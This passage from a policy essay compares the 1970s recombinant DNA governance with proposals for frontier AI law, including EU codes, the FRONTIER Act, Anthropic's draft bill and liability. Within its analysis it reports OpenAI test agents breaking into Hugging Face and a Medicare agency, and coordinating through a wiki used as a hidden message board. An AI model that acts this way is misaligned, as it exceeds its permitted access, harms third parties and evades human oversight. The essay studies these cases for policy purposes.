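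The principles also lack the precision that made the biologists' rules useful. An inspector can check whether air flows into a P3 laboratory, but Blue and Hogan ask how anyone could tell whether AI researchers and policymakers were having the "healthy" exchange that one of the principles recommends. Quartz similarly argues that AI needs industry-wide agreement on which kinds of research are hazardous and how to limit them. NIH also gave the 1975 statement force by adopting it, while no comparable funder required researchers to follow the 2017 principles.

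The vagueness may partly result from a broader agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), said the 1975 meeting concentrated "on the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering. The 2017 conference had sessions on economics, law and ethics as well as safety, so it answered this common criticism of the original. But Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the 1975 meeting had succeeded largely because the organisers restricted it to scientific questions. A conference that also takes up disputes about values can probably agree only on more general wording.

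Blue and Hogan object mainly to the people in charge. Publicly funded scientists led the original meeting, while those behind the AI conference were wealthy individuals and technology organisations with a financial interest in the subject. Well-known critics of existing AI harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, did not take part. The institute also copied the model after a review in 2000, attended by many of the original organisers, had found it out of date. The review concluded that commercial conflicts and polarised opinion had made a broader range of participants necessary.

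They also argue that talk of human extinction distracts from known harms such as surveillance and discrimination. This argument has weakened since 2024, because AI agents have broken into real organisations without being instructed to. Their criticism of who took part does not depend on how serious the long-term risks are.

### Scarce chips and a few developers

AI may be easier to regulate in two respects than recombinant DNA was. Frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. By contrast, Berg told Grace that the recombinant DNA method had become so simple that a school class could use it with materials anyone could buy. No government could have tracked everyone able to do that.

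Roughly speaking, a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would take about 790 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, while 10,000 such chips would take about a month. A company can hardly hide the purchase of that many chips, or the building and power supply they need, which gives a regulator an advantage. The United States already restricts exports of this hardware.

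Control becomes harder once a model is trained, because running it may take only a few chips. It also becomes harder over time for any given level of ability. If better chips and methods together cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips now would take about 120 after four years. Vermeer also says that effective control may be impossible if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers. Rules on chips therefore suit the newest and largest models better than older abilities that now need few chips.

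The small number of frontier developers also helps a government. When the Trump administration forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to deal with only one company. But large companies can lobby effectively, and a national government has little direct power over developers abroad.

These control points differ from NIH's grants because private companies own most of the chips and models. A government therefore generally needs legal authority to inspect or restrict them. If AI is easier to control than recombinant DNA was, that supports binding law much more than self-governance.

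### Which lessons transfer

The 1974 moratorium is a reasonable precedent for a short halt to specific, well-described work. The biologists asked for a halt to only a few types of experiment, partly so that other scientists would be more likely to agree. A pause in one risky kind of AI training, agreed by all the companies that do it, would be similar if each company could verify that the others had stopped. An indefinite halt to all frontier development would be a much larger sacrifice. Grace could not tell whether the biologists would have accepted anything comparable, even if their experiments had looked more dangerous.

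Letting experts write detailed rules and frequently revise them also carries over to AI, provided that somebody else can make developers follow the rules. NIH enforced the rules through funding, and an AI regulator could do so by controlling which models can be sold.

The Cambridge review board is a good precedent for involving the public. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester at the city's hearing in the summer of 1976 whose sign read "No recombination without representation!" In it, the historian Luis Campos says that people often weigh the promise and risks of new technologies in familiar ways. Ordinary residents could study the evidence on AI and propose conditions, as they did in Cambridge. But Cambridge could regulate Harvard's laboratory because the laboratory was in the city. Banning a data centre does not stop a city's residents from using a model that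 runs elsewhere, or protect them from its effects, so a similar board for AI would need to advise a national government or a large state.

The good safety record of recombinant DNA is no evidence that AI will be harmless, because that record is probably due in large part to the biology of the bacteria.

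## Ways to make binding law keep up, and what they cost

NIH could revise its grades for recombinant DNA every few months because no statute fixed them. A legislature that wants AI law to be as easy to update has to decide how much detail to put in the statute and who may change the rest.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's computers. It could write a precise rule: "A developer must block connections from its test environment to any outside address not on a written list, and a person must inspect the connection logs every 24 hours." Or it could write a broad standard: "A developer must take reasonable care to keep its agents out of systems they have no permission to use."

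Engineers can follow the rule without a lawyer, and an inspector can quickly check whether they have. But a list of permitted addresses might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through a software store that they used for their work, so the list would probably have included it. Under the standard, a court could still ask whether a careful company would have kept testing after its staff saw the agents' message board in May and again in June. However, OpenAI could not have known in advance exactly what the court would consider reasonable, and the court might have taken years to decide.

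Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Louis Kaplow's economic analysis of this choice. A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers have to settle its content in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because somebody has to work out what it means in each case. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying them to one case. If there are n cases a year and the rule lasts T years before it is out of date, the rule is cheaper when

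n × T > (R − S)/(s − r).

Suppose the rule costs $10 million to write and $100,000 per case to apply, while the standard costs $1 million to write and $400,000 per case. The right-hand side is then 30. A rule that lasts ten years is cheaper than the standard if there are more than three cases a year, but a rule that lasts one year is cheaper only if there are more than 30. Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, so n and T are both small, which favours standards.

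The calculation leaves out the burden of uncertainty on the people who have to obey. From 1995 to 1998, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit and instead required drivers to travel at a reasonable speed. The state's supreme court then held that this requirement was too vague to enforce. Laws with heavy penalties need clear wording, so a standard alone is a poor basis for imprisoning an engineer.

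### Layered law and the EU's code of practice

Legislators can set a broad duty in the statute and let a regulator supply the details. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, suggested this approach for AI because regulators can amend guidelines faster than legislatures can amend statutes. EU data protection law partly works this way. It has no specific rules for security cameras, but it applies to them, and regulators explain how in guidelines. By 2018, these regulators had adopted more than 250 guidelines and similar documents.

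Layered law answers the doubt about slow legislation, and much of the doubt about systems that change after lawmakers have described them. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change some details, such as the compute threshold, through binding delegated acts. The EU treaties limit these acts to non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission could not use them to create a licensing system for frontier models.

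The other layer is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells companies how they can meet the Act's duties for these models. Independent experts led the drafting, which began at the end of September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the code on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began. The drafting still took a little over nine months, compared with 39 for the Act. A capability that doubles every seven months would grow about 2.5-fold in the time it took to draft the code and about 48-fold in the time it took to produce the Act.

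The rules on incidents show how the layers work together. The Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" is a standard, which the code turns into deadlines for a first report, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. If the deadlines prove too long, the participants can revise the code without amending the Act. But somebody still has to interpret the categories. For example, when OpenAI's agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board, the five-day deadline applied only if that was a serious cybersecurity breach.

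Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies. Meta, which has not signed, has to show this some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. The code offers less protection than a harmonised standard would. The arrangement is still stronger than ordinary soft law because the Commission can fine a company that meets neither the code nor the Act.

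Using delegated acts and codes to keep the law current weakens democratic control. Parliament can block a delegated act, but it did not vote on the code, and companies that would have to follow the code commented on its drafts. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that bodies that write such rules need democratic legitimacy and sufficient checks on their power.

In the United States, agency rulemaking can be slow too. Dickinson cites Thomas McGarity's finding that requirements for analysis and the threat of lawsuits have made it rigid and burdensome. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Under Secretary for AI Security at the Commerce Department 180 days to issue minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. That deadline is optimistic, because the Under Secretary would still have to follow the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

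### Review and expiry clauses

A review clause requires someone to reconsider a rule at fixed intervals, which helps when a legislature would otherwise forget it. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the safety framework requirements at least once a year and the coverage thresholds at least every two years.

The power to change the thresholds has a serious flaw, because the Under Secretary could only raise them. The official could exempt harmless models as chips get cheaper, but if better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

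An expiry clause, often called a sunset clause, ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces legislators to act on what they have learned. The draft of the Great American AI Act released in June 2026 used one for preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the states would lose some of their power over AI for three years. A year earlier, Republicans had proposed blocking state AI regulation for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei called that proposal "far too blunt an instrument".

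The length of a freeze matters a great deal if capabilities grow exponentially. A capability that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold in three years and about 145,000-fold in ten. Such a trend is unlikely to continue for a decade, but the comparison shows why a short freeze is less risky than a long one.

A shorter freeze did not satisfy every critic of the June draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* explains that the draft would have stopped states from legislating on how companies build AI systems, which critics consider the most important stage for safety.

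Expiry also gives opponents of a rule an advantage, since they only have to prevent its renewal. In the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, a minority could do this. The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If a safety rule has a 90% chance of renewal each time, it has a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. An expiry date is therefore better suited to technical details, which a regulator can replace, than to the duty itself.

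### Outside evaluation

A law can also require companies to let outsiders examine their models. This partly answers the doubt about whether lawmakers can understand the models, because they don't have to if they can rely on a competent evaluator. It also helps the law keep up as models change, since an evaluator can adopt a new test without waiting for a new statute.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a company could have used it as a defence if a certified model injured someone or damaged property. This would have rewarded companies for having their models examined, but injured people could have lost their claims as a result.

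AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report misconduct by them, but it would not itself have required audits. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the federal draft of June 2026 greatly expanded that idea.

The FRONTIER Act, which came out of that draft, has three tiers of duties.

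| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Have a licensed evaluator assess it continuously |

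The yearly audit checks whether a company has kept to its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The licensed evaluator has to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, and cover internal use of models as well as public releases. Internal use would include evaluations like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The evaluator would report at least every six months, and within seven days if a new capability invalidated an earlier conclusion. Licence applicants would have to explain how their methods would keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if technical change made those methods obsolete. Few of the laws discussed so far address the pacing problem so directly.

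The bill's test of adequacy is less reassuring. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. No evaluator can yet measure the probability of a catastrophe precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, and many people would reject the model in either case.

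The companies would choose and pay their evaluators. The bill requires evaluators to be independent of the AI industry, but one that depends on a few large clients still has a reason to be lenient. Evaluators would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity may persuade more organisations to become evaluators, but the main penalty for carelessness would be losing their licence.

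If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days to write the rules, the largest companies would not have to hire an outside evaluator until at least 18 months after the bill became law. In 18 months, a capability that doubles every seven months grows about six-fold.

### Incident reports

A duty to report incidents stays useful as AI changes, and it gives lawmakers evidence about systems that nobody fully understands. California's SB 53 sets a deadline of 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The National Law Review reports that senior House Democrats have asked five companies to tell Congress about incidents within 48 hours, though no law requires it.

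A deadline could have made OpenAI report the Medicare break-in sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have had to report the break-in by about 15 August, nearly four weeks before it emailed the Australian agency, if the break-in counted as a "loss of control", a term the bill does not define. But the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the bill's reporting section does not require a developer to tell the victim.

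The deadline starts only when the company learns of the incident. To give large developers a reason to look, the bill requires them to explain how they identify incidents and to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. A company at the bottom of the highest tier, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it might accept the fine for a short time to protect a major release. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, which may be the stronger threat.

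### Anthropic's draft and the power to stop a model

In June 2026, Anthropic said that transparency was no longer enough and that governance needed to "keep pace" with rapidly improving capabilities, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It proposed requiring outside evaluation and letting governments block dangerous models. By October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on these ideas.

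The draft became known for its high bar for blocking a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures, but differs more from the draft in who decides whether to act.

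| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Sources of danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from human control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control |
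| Evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The judge in Anthropic's draft would protect companies from a hasty or political decision, but could delay action in an emergency. Neither bill would have made it easy to stop OpenAI's agents in July. Both depend on risk rather than past damage, but the government would still have had to show that a break-in at one company threatened a much larger disaster. The government also did not know about the agents, so it could not have acted against them.

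The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the bill would regulate the company that drafted it. Anthropic replied that the policies were "sensible" and matched the framework it had published in June. That reply does not answer the charge that firms are writing their own rules, because Anthropic also wrote the framework.

The draft's content and timing support the charge. It would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model, and it was written a few months after export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. It also lists fewer dangers than the June framework, which covered four, according to Quartz (2026). One of those four, AI that accelerates AI development, is missing from the published descriptions of the blocking power.

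The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Strictly, there is no contradiction, because the draft would be a federal law. But Anthropic had also said that Congress should override state law only with a law at least as strong as its framework, and the draft's shorter list of dangers makes that doubtful.

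However, the draft would place burdens on Anthropic that no federal law does now, including outside evaluation and public reports on new models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. He also worries about preemption in proposals from members of Congress. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too many state laws.

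Companies will influence any technical law, because they have much of the knowledge that legislators need. A draft with a company's name on it is at least easier to scrutinise than private advice, and Congress can compare it with rival bills. Their influence is more dangerous when an agency depends on the same few companies for years, as it would under any of these proposals.

### Liability and existing law

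Dickinson would rely mainly on existing law. He argues that the general law on negligence, defective products, fraud and defamation can deal with most harms from AI, because it concerns what people do to one another rather than the tools they use. In 1983 a Georgia court allowed a libel claim over a telephone directory that had misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson reasons that if a company can be liable for a printing error, there is no need for a new law on chatbots that make false statements about people.

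Negligence law can also become stricter without a vote. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it costs $2 million to isolate a group of agents, and there is a 1% chance that they will otherwise cause a loss of $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million, so the company can omit the precaution. If more capable agents raise the chance to 5%, the expected loss is $5 million and the same omission becomes negligent.

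Dickinson thinks statutes about particular technologies, by contrast, tend to become outdated. Early laws on lifts specified the strength of ropes, and a Minnesota law of 1901 required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers. Ten years later Congress extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. When computers became ordinary office equipment, the ban on exceeding "authorized access" could be read to make checking personal email at work a crime if the employer's policy forbade it. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons.

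This example does not support Dickinson's conclusion as well as he thinks. The words that caused the trouble were vague, so the case also shows the risk of broad standards. Courts can adapt a law, but they are not always quicker than Congress. The Supreme Court first interpreted this statute 35 years after it was passed, and lower courts had disagreed about it for decades.

The main objection is that courts usually act after someone has suffered harm. Dickinson prefers this timing because judges then know the facts and do not have to guess about the future. His view is reasonable for a false statement or a car accident. It is much less persuasive for a catastrophe, since money cannot undo one and the company responsible may be unable to pay.

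AI's opacity also makes fault harder to prove. Dickinson gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The cause could be a programming choice, poor training data or several systems interacting in a way nobody foresaw. He admits that the usual tests are hard to apply to such cases, but says that courts have several options, including leaving some victims without compensation. A legislature could instead make developers liable without proof of fault. Courts would then not have to find the cause inside the model, but companies might withhold useful products whose risks they could not insure.

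Liability and regulation can also work together. Records that a safety law requires a company to keep could later help a victim prove what the company knew. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have left general state law and common-law claims in place, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

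### Slowing the technology

All these designs try to make the law faster or more durable. The alternative is to slow AI development until the law can catch up. If companies slowed development so that a capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow about 2.8-fold during a 12-month legislative process instead of 8-fold.

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* took up this idea in July 2026, and Amodei followed in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. CNA reported his warning that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in six months to a year. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these, and OpenAI promised to match it. Neither commitment requires a company to slow down. Trump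 dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

Campaigners such as Irreplaceable want a complete halt. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Models in 2026 have already shown the first two abilities to some degree, so which systems the ban covered would depend heavily on how many criteria a system had to meet and how fully.

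Today, developers can carry on while Congress argues, so a slow legislature benefits opponents of regulation. But under the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, companies could not resume advanced work until the agency existed, which would give them a strong reason to help create it quickly. People who wanted a permanent halt would have a reason to delay the agency. The pause would also have to become law first, facing the same filibuster and probable veto as any other AI bill.

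Opponents say that a slowdown would let rivals, especially China, take the lead. The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead American companies are and whether rivals can get enough chips. A three-month pause would be much less risky for a country with a one-year lead than for one with a two-month lead. Crowell & Moring reported in November that Congress might restrict chip exports further before the new members took their seats. Further restrictions could preserve a lead for longer, but they might also make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown.

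American antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary slowdown because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could treat a promise to delay new models as such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies can probably share safety research or agree on test methods with less risk. A joint pause would carry much less legal risk if Congress exempted it or a statute ordered all of them to stop. Antitrust law is therefore a stronger objection to self-governance than to binding law.

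Each company would also need to know that the others had slowed down. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they cannot tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. They would need records of how the chips were used, or people inside the company who could check. Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide some of this evidence if governments or other companies trusted them. They could not check a developer in another country unless that country's government let them in, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention have not agreed on inspections in more than 50 years.
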